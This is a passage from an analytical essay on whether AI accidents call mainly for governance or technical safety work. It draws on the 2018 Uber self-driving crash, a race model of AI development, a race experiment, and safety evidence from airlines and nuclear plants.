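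Byrnes accepted that getting everyone to follow the manual requires coordination, but he saw no reason not to want the manual as well. Krueger replied that writing it was an incredibly ambitious goal, and that more researchers should choose moderate ones. He also thought people would find it much easier to coordinate on never building AGI than on waiting until they could build it safely. Byrnes answered that alignment could be necessary even if it is not enough. If coordination only delays AGI, somebody will need the manual when the delay ends. The manual might also show that some ways of building AGI are safer than others, and people could then agree to avoid the dangerous ones.

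The disagreement turns largely on whether the world could refrain from building AGI indefinitely. If it could, there would be no AGI accidents to prevent. Otherwise, even developers with the right incentives would need someone to have worked out how to prevent them. Byrnes's distinction therefore matters even if Krueger is right about what causes most of the risk. In his talk later that year, Krueger asked for much more technical work that supports governance, a request that would change what technical researchers do but does not call for fewer of them.

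David Johnston, another commenter on Krueger's post, thought that reducing structural risk depends on understanding which actions are dangerous and stopping people from taking them. Finding new ways to get AI to do impressive things, "safely or otherwise", seemed less important to him. His view doesn't support the idea that accident prevention is a governance problem, because he was writing about structural risk and assumed that a solution to alignment would deal with accidents.

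### Casper's case for institutions

Stephen Casper's early 2025 essay *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge* is probably the nearest thing to the full argument. Judging by the history of human conflict and engineering disasters, Casper thought an AI catastrophe was very unlikely to result from the choices of people who were following the best safety practices of their time. He added in the comments that people are more likely than not already good enough at alignment. Together these claims come close to premise 4, if that premise means that the necessary knowledge exists. Casper concluded that the AI safety community's "core priorities" should be building governments' capacity, increasing transparency and accountability, and preparing for disasters.

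His question about best practice is not enough to establish premise 4. Suppose 950 of 1,000 developers ignore best practice and 50 follow it, and all have a one in ten chance of a serious accident whether or not they follow it. About 95 of the 100 accidents will then come from developers who ignored best practice, even though following it would have prevented none of them. To know what better incentives would achieve, we also need to know how much safer the careful developers are.

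In his main example, Casper argued that nuclear technology reliably does what its users want, but that the world is still in danger of nuclear war for institutional reasons. This is a good reason to worry about conflict and misuse, but it is much weaker evidence about accidents. Casper himself welcomed the fact that catastrophic failures of nuclear power plants are very rare.

A technical alignment researcher replied that inventing BSL-4, the strictest level of biological containment, wasn't a waste of time just because some laboratories study potential pandemic viruses without it. The researcher wanted some people to make such precautions cheap and easy to use, others to campaign for their use, and others to argue against the most dangerous experiments. The researcher also doubted that the field was neglecting governance, and guessed that one prominent careers organisation was already steering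 people towards governance and outreach about as much as towards technical alignment.

Casper answered that he was addressing mainly the leading AI companies and their allies, whose focus on alignment he considered out of proportion to its usefulness. He was not saying that alignment solutions shouldn't exist.

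## The Uber crash of 2018 and its several causes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The crash is the only AI accident that Zwetsloot and Dafoe examine in their article.

In their account, commentators first blamed the car's "incredibly brittle" vision system. Later investigations showed that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but that engineers had deliberately turned it off because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

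The evidence for this pressure comes from journalists. Business Insider spoke to employees and saw documents suggesting that the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, during a ride planned for around April 2018.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the most thorough investigation nine months after the article. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) supports much of the article's account, but also shows that the vision system had failed.

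### The last six seconds

The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. It could have stopped in about 2.1 seconds, but the software did not detect the imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took Herzberg for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
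| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
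| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends, an alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The operator takes the wheel |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded those positions, so it repeatedly treated Herzberg as a new object with no history of movement. When it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough to predict any movement, it assumed that she was travelling along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles normally do. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it was not designed to assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from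 a crossing. It could predict that such a person would cross only by continuously classifying them as a pedestrian and observing their speed.

Two separate systems could have braked in an emergency. One was Uber's own software. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second whenever avoiding a collision seemed to need very hard braking, so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. If braking within set limits could still avoid the collision after that second, the software would brake. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would soften the impact. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay to keep false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres.

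Removing this delay alone would probably not have saved Herzberg. Uber limited deceleration to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by only 5 metres per second squared each second. From a steady speed, the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach maximum braking, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. By a rough calculation, it would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39 mph.

The other system was the automatic emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found its system would have avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, also recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy. A standard car of the same model either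 avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber and Volvo gave technical reasons for switching Volvo's system off. Its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's, so the two were likely to misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. The NTSB did not mention competitive or career pressure in its findings. This doesn't refute Business Insider's sources, since a car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles can be dangerous and also make a poor impression on a chief executive. But if the technical reasons were genuine, the engineers might have turned the braking off without any pressure.

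### The operator, the company and the state

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. She last looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up only one second before it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond. It named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

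It treated her inattention as more than a personal failing. People who supervise a machine that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. This operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had checked recordings of the operator in Tempe.

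About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew of each test car from two to one. It explained that a new tablet had made it easier to record the car's mistakes, and that with one operator per car it could run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, use two. If they also did so at the time of the crash, competition did not force every company to use one operator. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, suggested in a separate statement that Uber had dropped the second person partly because everything was going so well. He considered this another case of complacency.

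Uber's self-driving unit had over 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had the duties of a safety manager but no experience in the field. The unit nonetheless knew about the hazard that killed Herzberg. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators regularly met people crossing the road away from pedestrian crossings, and their training included motorised dummies that did the same. Even so, the engineers had built software that made little allowance for pedestrians who did this.

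Managers had heard more general warnings too. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) reported that a manager in the self-driving division had raised concerns just days before the crash. *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018) reported that a leaked email had warned top management about frequent accidents. The number of accidents is weak evidence by itself, because in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in self-driving mode, another vehicle had hit the test car. But a company with a working safety department would have had someone whose job was to investigate the warning.

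Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission or explain its safety precautions, as long as an operator was in the car. California had required permits since 2014. The permit conditions listed by the NTSB include operator training and active monitoring of the car, but not a second operator, so a similar rule in Arizona might not have prevented the crash. The NTSB noted that no comprehensive study had examined whether such state rules work. The federal government asked developers for safety reports, but submission was voluntary and nobody assessed the contents.

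### Uber's changes after the crash

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed its software and its organisation:

- The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crossing, and it kept an object's previous positions when it changed the object's type.
- It no longer delayed emergency braking, and it braked to soften a collision that it could not avoid.
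- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. Uber had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority.
- Each car carried two operators, and a camera alerted the driver and a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.
- A separate safety department, led by people with long experience in safety management, took over training and operational safety.

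Uber then ran a September 2018 version of its software on the sensor data from the crash. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross the car's path, and began to brake more than four seconds before it. Uber said this would have prevented the crash.

Uber ran the simulation itself, already knowing which crash the software had to avoid. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, adds that this version contained other changes, so the result does not show which one mattered most. It also notes that Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash. Even so, the simulation is fairly strong evidence that better engineering could have saved Herzberg without a second operator or a new law. It also suggests that the remedy was feasible, since Uber had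 it about six months later.

### Which causes were necessary

A cause is necessary if the harm would not have happened without it. The table below applies this test to the main causes of Herzberg's death, starting with those closest to the impact. The answers are estimates and become less certain further down the table.

| Cause | Kind | Would removing it alone have prevented the death? | Who could have removed it? |
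|---|---|---|---|
| Herzberg crossed at night, away from a crossing | Individual | Yes | Herzberg; perhaps the city, whose brick path on the median looked like a walkway |
| The operator was watching her phone | Individual and organisational | Probably | The operator; her supervisors |
| Uber's software delayed emergency braking | Technical | Probably not, under the same braking limits | Uber's engineers |
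| Volvo's emergency braking was off | Technical | Probably | Engineers at Uber and Volvo |
| The software failed to identify Herzberg or predict her path | Technical | Probably | Uber's engineers |
| Uber used one operator and rarely checked recordings | Organisational | Possibly | Uber's managers |
| Uber had no safety department or plan | Organisational | Possibly | Uber's executives |
| Engineers felt career and market pressure | Structural | Unknown | Uber's executives; lawmakers, in part |
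| Arizona did not review test plans | Structural | Unknown; it depends on the conditions | Arizona's government |

The crash supports premise 2, that developers leave safety techniques unused or trade them for performance. The car already had a working safety device, and Uber switched it off. Uber could also have anticipated the hazard and did find a remedy, so it looks like a more careful company would have prevented the accident with the knowledge of the time. Premise 4, that few serious accidents would remain if developers had the right incentives, depends on many accidents being like this one.

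The 2019 article overstates the evidence for premise 1, that competition and career pressure lead competent developers to accept safety risks. Uber accepted risks, but the NTSB traced its failures to an inadequate safety culture, which can result from inexperience or overconfidence as well as competition. Premise 3 does not fit this crash at all, because a change in one agent's behaviour would probably have prevented it, whatever other developers did. Greater attention from the operator or more caution from Uber would have been enough.

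Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right that the car had detected something in time, but their account goes straight from the vision system to the brakes and overlooks one of the necessary causes, the software's failure to understand what it had detected. Their conclusion that technical work is not enough still holds, because Uber had to decide to use the technology it already had.

### Where to break the chain

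If career pressure led engineers to switch off the brakes, and the lack of brakes led to Herzberg's death, removing any necessary link in that chain would have prevented the death, as in the power-grid example. The pressure came earlier in the chain, but that doesn't make it the real cause or the best thing to change, since a link's position doesn't show how easy it is to remove.

Distant causes are also less likely to be necessary for an accident. Suppose, for illustration, that even without any pressure, Uber had a 60% chance of switching off Volvo's braking because of the radar conflict. Removing the pressure would then have kept the braking on in 40% of cases. If the braking avoided the collision 85% of the time, as in Volvo's simulation, removing the pressure would have prevented the crash in 34% of cases by keeping the braking on. Solving the radar conflict and leaving the braking on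 would have prevented it in 85%.

This calculation leaves out other effects the pressure may have had. A less hurried company might also have kept the second operator and checked its recordings. That is the best reply in favour of early links, since removing one may prevent many different accidents rather than the single accident that removing a late link may prevent. *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung, 2000) makes the related argument that where technology changes quickly and competition is fierce, sources of danger change too often for companies to manage risk just by responding to past accidents. Some of Uber's employees also worried, after the company introduced its new safety rules, that it might not have fixed the internal problems behind the dangerous practices, as they told Business Insider.

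All six of the NTSB's recommendations deal with governance. They include mandatory safety reports to the federal regulator, reviews of test plans in Arizona and a complete safety management system at Uber. The NTSB also thought that Uber's organisational changes could have "the most long-term benefit". However, Uber had already made the main technical repairs by then, so the recommendations do not show that it would have been better to start with governance in March 2018.

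A measure that acts late in the causal chain can prevent many accidents too. Suppose a hurried company leaves ten different faults in its cars, and each would cause one pedestrian's death over a decade. Repairing one fault saves one life, while a change in management that halves the danger from every fault saves five. Emergency braking acts only in the last two seconds, but if it avoids 85% of collisions with pedestrians, it saves 8.5 lives on average, because it works whichever fault put the car on course to hit someone. The value of a safety measure depends on how many routes to harm it blocks, how reliably it blocks them and what it costs.

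### Engineering, management and law as one system

Safety researchers have long looked for the causes of accidents at more than one level. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described risk management as one system with several levels, from legislators through managers and work planners to the people who operate the equipment. He thought that studying each level separately, as academic disciplines usually do, could not explain large modern accidents. Competition and rapid technological change put stress on the whole system, and people at every level adapt to them. Decisions that each seem reasonable locally can together bring the work close to the limit of what is safe.

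Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a related model called STAMP, short for Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes. It treats safety as a problem of control. Each level of a system imposes constraints on the level below, such as a rule that somebody must watch the road, and needs feedback on whether the constraints hold. Accidents happen when the constraints are missing or inadequate, or when nobody enforces them.

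Uber's ban on phone use was a constraint, and its camera could have provided feedback, but supervisors seldom looked at the recordings. The manager's warning was feedback from inside the company to its leaders. Arizona had set hardly any constraints on tests with an operator in the car, and had no application process through which it could have learned how Uber supervised its operators. The software was supposed to control the brakes, but it had the wrong information about what was in front of the car.

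In these models, governance stands above engineering in that laws and managers set constraints for engineers. This resembles the claim that technical safety is part of governance, but it gives no reason to spend less on engineering. Wahlström and Rollenhagen (2014) apply the idea of control to safety management and count technology among its basic components, along with people, organisation and information. A controller at any level can use only the means available to it. For example, better cameras let Uber's supervisors learn within seconds that a driver had looked away, which they could not have done by occasionally reviewing old recordings.

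Automatic braking also shows how governance and technical safety depend on each other. Federal standards did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber broke none of them by switching off Volvo's system. A rule that test cars must keep such a system on, or replace it with one at least as good, might have saved Herzberg. But lawmakers could have written that rule only because engineers had already built braking systems that could detect pedestrians.

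## Whether competition makes developers less careful

According to Premise 1, competition and career pressure lead competent developers to accept safety risks. Uber's engineers accepted a serious risk, but nobody can tell from one crash how careful they would have been without competitors. Testing the premise requires comparing developers under more pressure with developers under less. Theorists have modelled the pressure on AI developers, experimenters have simulated it with paid volunteers, and economists have looked for its effects in the safety records of airlines and nuclear plants.

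### A mathematical model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams racing to build the first true AI, which they assumed would be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, a random number between zero and some maximum, and then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the other teams took.

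A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams cut their precautions even though they can't shift the harm onto outsiders, since a disaster is just as bad for the team that causes it as for everyone else.

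The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Say the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety s. The runner-up can win only by choosing a safety level below s − D. If it goes just below, its AI works with a probability of almost s − D, so overtaking is worth about that much. If it holds back, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e, so holding back is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays when

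s − D > (1 − e)s, or equivalently s > D/e.

The highest safety level the leader can choose without the runner-up overtaking it is therefore D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.75 and the chance of disaster drops to 25%. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the same lead allows total safety. The leader wins in all these cases, so greater enmity makes the AI more dangerous without changing who builds it.

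Armstrong and colleagues also calculated the overall risk for any number of teams, averaged over their possible capabilities, and varied what the teams know. If capabilities range from 0 to 2 and enmity is 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
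| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more knowledge of capabilities both generally increase the risk here. A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability has less reason to expect a small cut in safety to decide the race, whereas a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has to respond. But extra teams can make a disaster less likely, for example when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team seldom beats many others.

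None of this confirms premise 1, because Armstrong and colleagues assume its central mechanism. They subtract safety from capability to get a team's score, so more safety always lowers its chance of winning. They also leave out customers, courts and regulators. Their model can help work out how strong the pressure would be if safety did slow developers down, and it suggests that the pressure depends heavily on how close the rivals are and how much each would mind losing.

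In the model, any team can be certain of avoiding a disaster by choosing s = 1, which lowers its score by a full point (though research might reduce this loss). Whenever a disaster happens in the model, therefore, the winning team knew how to prevent it. The model leaves out accidents that happen because nobody knows how to prevent them, so it can't be used to estimate how many accidents are of that kind.

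### An experiment with paired players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave people recruited online a similar choice. Their main analysis covers 338 participants. Each played one of two companies in a technological race and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. A Safe move advanced the company by one step and an Unsafe move by 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with more steps won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split it.

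Players also earned points in each round. They got 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. But every Unsafe move increased the player's risk of a setback, which wiped out all earnings from the race. Only players who won or tied could have a setback. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

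The prize gave players a strong reason to choose Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe. In a race of the expected length, nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would tie with 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe just once, that player would win with about 110 points. Even in the 90% group, that player would have only a 10% chance of losing those points, and so could expect about 99. But if both players in that group always chose Unsafe, they would tie and could expect only about 7 points each.

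Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and players' general attitude to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, would predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group.

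The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Players in this group chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. The difference from the other groups was barely significant in a direct comparison and not significant after adjustment for players' backgrounds. The groups also differed in other ways. For example, 69% of players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

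The results most relevant to premise 1 come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance. Players' odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after an opponent's Unsafe move as after a Safe one, depending on which other factors the analysis included. This looks like the defensive reaction people fear in a real race. But in the type of analysis the researchers had registered, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

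The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also included their first move of the game. After a round in which only one player had chosen Unsafe, that player was, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when further ahead.

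As Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, every player had one rival and competed for the same prize under the same rules, so the experiment didn't vary the level of competition. Unsafe moves also earned 1.4 points more than Safe ones in every round, whatever the opponent did, so even a player who didn't care about winning had a reason to choose them. To measure the effect of competition, the researchers would have needed another group with the same risks and earnings but either no rival or a much smaller prize for winning. Their advice that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure therefore goes beyond what they measured.

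Older experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, support premise 1 more directly. Participants often took greater risks when a gamble could improve their position relative to others, when they were unlikely to win, or when the winner took more of the prize. The size of the effect depended on the rules and the participants, and few of the experiments resembled a technological race. They still make it plausible that ordinary people will gamble to beat a rival, but it is less clear how far this applies to companies, which have to consider lawyers, insurers and their reputations.

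### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines offer a long record of accidents at real companies. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. For each airline and year, she compared the number of accidents with the previous year's operating margin, which is the share of revenue left after operating expenses. Using the previous year's margin made it less likely that any link came from accidents hurting profits. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign routes, flying conditions in Alaska, and industry-wide changes in a given year.

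Rose found that more profitable airlines had fewer accidents. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with a 7.4% lower accident rate, for example 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The basic result just missed conventional statistical significance, but it became stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This counts against the simple explanation that some managers are good at both making money and preventing accidents.

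The link seemed strongest for small airlines, where her estimates were two to three times as large, and she found no clear link for the six largest. She suggested that large airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates air safety, might supervise them more tightly. Data on incidents (hazardous events short of an accident) showed a similar pattern among small and medium-sized airlines, but among large ones, higher profits went with more reported incidents. Incident data are less reliable than accident data, because a conscientious airline may report more of what goes wrong.

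Rose's study is good evidence that companies short of money take less care. That supports premise 1 only if competition causes the shortage. It often does, but a recession can too, and a company can face fierce competition while its investors keep it well funded. Rose wrote that her findings are not an argument for or against economic deregulation of the industry.

That change, in 1978, was a more direct test of competition. Regulators had previously limited price competition, and in a separate paper Rose describes growing concern that the good safety record of American jet airlines had depended on those limits. Her accident data show no increase in risk after 1978. Accident rates fell substantially over the period from 1957 to 1986, though better aircraft and air traffic control contributed to the decline, so rates might have fallen faster without the extra competition.

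A later study complicates the link with profits. Madsen's study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, publicised by Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when they were doing either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal went with a 7% lower chance of an accident, so airlines close to their goal were at the greatest risk. Madsen doubted that managers consciously cut safety spending to reach a target.

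If this finding is right, temptation is strongest when a target is almost within reach. That situation resembles the career pressure in premise 1 more than a general shortage of money does, and it fits the race model, in which a leader takes the greatest risks when a rival is close behind. The finding also makes Rose's result harder to generalise, since an airline in serious financial trouble may become more careful.

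### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Nuclear power is a better comparison, because only about half of the American industry moved to competitive markets. Many states began deregulating electricity in the late 1990s. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011) reports that utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent producers, who had to sell power at market prices. The other reactors stayed with utilities whose prices the states still regulated. Some policymakers worried that the new owners would neglect safety to increase their profits.

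Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes at the others over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced all reactors equally, such as a new national safety rule. She found that safety improved after the sales.

In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) reported fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions by the regulator, lower radiation exposure for workers, and fewer "initiating events" (unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction). She called the individual estimates noisy because such events are rare, but they pointed in the same direction. The plants also produced more electricity, so the safety improvements did not come from running them less.

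Her explanation was that owners in a competitive market lost money by operating unsafely. A nuclear plant is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner earns a large profit for every hour it operates and loses that profit when it shuts down. Good maintenance prevents both malfunctions and shutdowns. A regulated utility had less to lose because the rules let it set prices that covered its costs. On this account, more competition made owners more careful, which is the opposite of premise 1.

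A later reanalysis, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), identified problems with the data and methods of research on initiating events, which it defines more narrowly as unplanned emergency shutdowns. After correcting these problems, it found that the sales had a much smaller effect. The effect was not significant in data from before 2008, or when the analysis left out 2008 and 2009. Because the effect depends on those two years, it is weak evidence that competition made nuclear power safer. But neither analysis found that competition made it more dangerous.

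Any improvement after the sales may have come partly from more experienced owners rather than from competition. Davis and Wolfram note that the industry consolidated at the same time, until three companies controlled more than a third of American nuclear capacity.

Hausman's caveats matter even more for AI. Nobody can directly measure the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, so she had to assume that plants with fewer minor failures are also less likely to have a major one. Owners have too little reason to prevent a catastrophe because the law limits what they would have to pay after one. The incentive she described also depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. If the regulator were weaker, an owner might earn more by keeping a faulty reactor running. An owner who expects to close a plant soon may also not think repairs are worthwhile.

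### When customers, courts and regulators make safety pay

The race model differs from the nuclear industry mainly in the consequences of carelessness. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, and only the winner influences the result. A reactor's owner also has to satisfy a regulator and keep the plant running.

Askell and colleagues describe how ordinary markets can reward safety. If customers know how safe a product is, they can refuse to buy a dangerous one or pay less for it. A company that sells dangerous products also loses its reputation, and may face lawsuits or burdensome regulation. It therefore has a selfish reason to be careful, if it expects to stay in business long enough to suffer the consequences. Many people in companies also care about others regardless of profit, which usually makes the companies more careful still.

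These incentives can fail even without a rival. Customers may be unable to tell a safe product from a dangerous one. The company may think its product is safer than it is, and so spend too little on safety even if customers would pay for more. A badly run company can also make poor decisions about risk. Ending competition would not fix these failures, though outsiders may mistake them for its effects.

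Harm to people who aren't customers is a separate problem. Askell and colleagues cite Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. Such a fault endangers the buyer, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had no say in the purchase. Elaine Herzberg was not Uber's customer either, so she could not have chosen a safer company. Courts can address this problem by making companies pay for the harm, but in 2019 it was still unclear who would be liable when an autonomous system injured someone.

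Liability can also make a company act sooner. American law requires nuclear operators to insure against damage outside their plants, partly through charges that reactor owners pay after an accident. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, examined this system when the required cover was about $660 million. They found that higher charges give owners more incentive to install safety systems quickly.

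Askell and colleagues thought that AI companies had the same kinds of incentives to be careful as other companies, but that these incentives appeared to be weaker. Customers can't inspect a complex machine learning model and judge how likely it is to fail. Passengers can't inspect an airliner's software either, but airlines answer to a regulator that sets minimum standards. Where AI developers have no such regulator, safety depends much more on their own judgement and on what their customers notice.

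The reward for speed varies too. Being first can bring a company patents, scarce researchers and customers who find it hard to switch. But a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that this is often the greater advantage. They say their own argument covers pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. An AI race might also have no finish line. Companies would still have a reason to hurry, especially if they were close together, but a company with a large lead would have less reason to trade safety for speed.

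### The conditions under which premise 1 holds

Competition is most likely to make a competent developer less careful under these conditions:

- **Precautions cost speed or performance.** This was true of the two extra months of testing in the power-grid example. It was much less true of maintenance at a nuclear plant, which also kept the plant earning money.
- **Getting ahead is valuable and the result is close.** On closeness, the race model agrees with Dafoe's account of competitive pressure.
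- **The developer can escape much of the cost of an accident.** It may be able to do so because customers can't see the danger, because the victims are outsiders, or because the damage exceeds anything it could pay.
- **No outside body enforces a minimum.** A regulator that can stop an unsafe product removes the riskiest options for every competitor.

The conditions don't all have to hold at once. In the race model, the winning team bears the full harm of any disaster it causes, but it takes the risk anyway if losing would be bad enough. A company that can leave others to bear the harm from an accident may be careless even without competition. Airlines and nuclear plants have strong safety regulators, so the evidence from those industries doesn't show how developers behave without one.

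Competition can also affect common and rare failures differently. If the agent in the power-grid example tripped a switch every week, the city would soon replace it with the rival's product, so the firm would have a commercial reason to fix the fault. If a fault burned out a transmission line once in ten years, the firm would lose no sales until the first power cut. Competition could make the agent more reliable from day to day while the firm neglected the more dangerous fault. Premise 1 is therefore more plausible for rare, severe accidents than for frequent, minor ones, but the statistical evidence is weakest for severe accidents because few have happened.

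## Whether safety research helps when developers compete

If a two-day test replaced the two months of testing in the power-grid example, the firm would have little reason to skip it. According to Premise 2, better techniques do not generally help in this way, because developers either leave them unused and sell the same product as before, or trade them for performance. A developer making that trade adopts the technique but then builds something more ambitious, so it takes about as much risk as before.

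### Risk compensation

Economists and psychologists call this second response risk compensation. People take more risk because an activity has become safer, which cancels some or all of the gain. In 1968, American regulators issued 29 safety standards for cars, covering features such as seat belts. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people in safer cars would give up some of that safety to drive more intensely, and concluded that the standards had made no difference overall. *Give PrEP a chance*, a medical article about the same worry in HIV prevention, notes that later work proved his results wrong.

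Evidence from cyclists is mixed. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study that found helmets had no effect on speed and another that found men, but not women, rode faster with a helmet. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, found that helmets reduced injuries and found little evidence of harm. Cyclists may compensate a little, but they seem to keep most of the benefit.

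Players in the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han were trying to beat a rival, which cyclists usually are not. Those who faced a maximum risk of 10% chose Unsafe only about eight percentage points more often than those who faced 60% or 90%. Even if the lower risk caused that whole difference, the players' riskier choices offset only a small part of a very large gain in safety. But unlike AI developers, the players could not use the extra safety to build a better product.

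### The safety-performance trade-off

*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) opens with a hypothetical case in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and explain the method to every company and government. A few years later, the systems companies deploy are just as risky as before. Trager, Bova, Dafoe and two colleagues built a model of how this could happen. Modeling Cooperation published an explanation of the model and worked with Trager to turn it into a web app.

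The model assumes a safety-performance trade-off, so the safer a company makes its system, the less capable the system can be. A safety breakthrough reduces the risk at every level of performance, so a company that changes nothing else has a safer product. But the company could instead use the breakthrough to offer more performance at the same risk as before. If its rival does this and it does not, it becomes less competitive.

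Some invented numbers for the power-grid agent show how the whole gain can disappear. An agent that controls more of the grid is worth more to the city, but it is also more likely to cause a power cut:

| Share of the grid the agent controls | Risk before the breakthrough | Risk if the breakthrough halves it | Risk if the breakthrough cuts it by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
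| Half | 2% | 1% | 0.2% |
| All | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |

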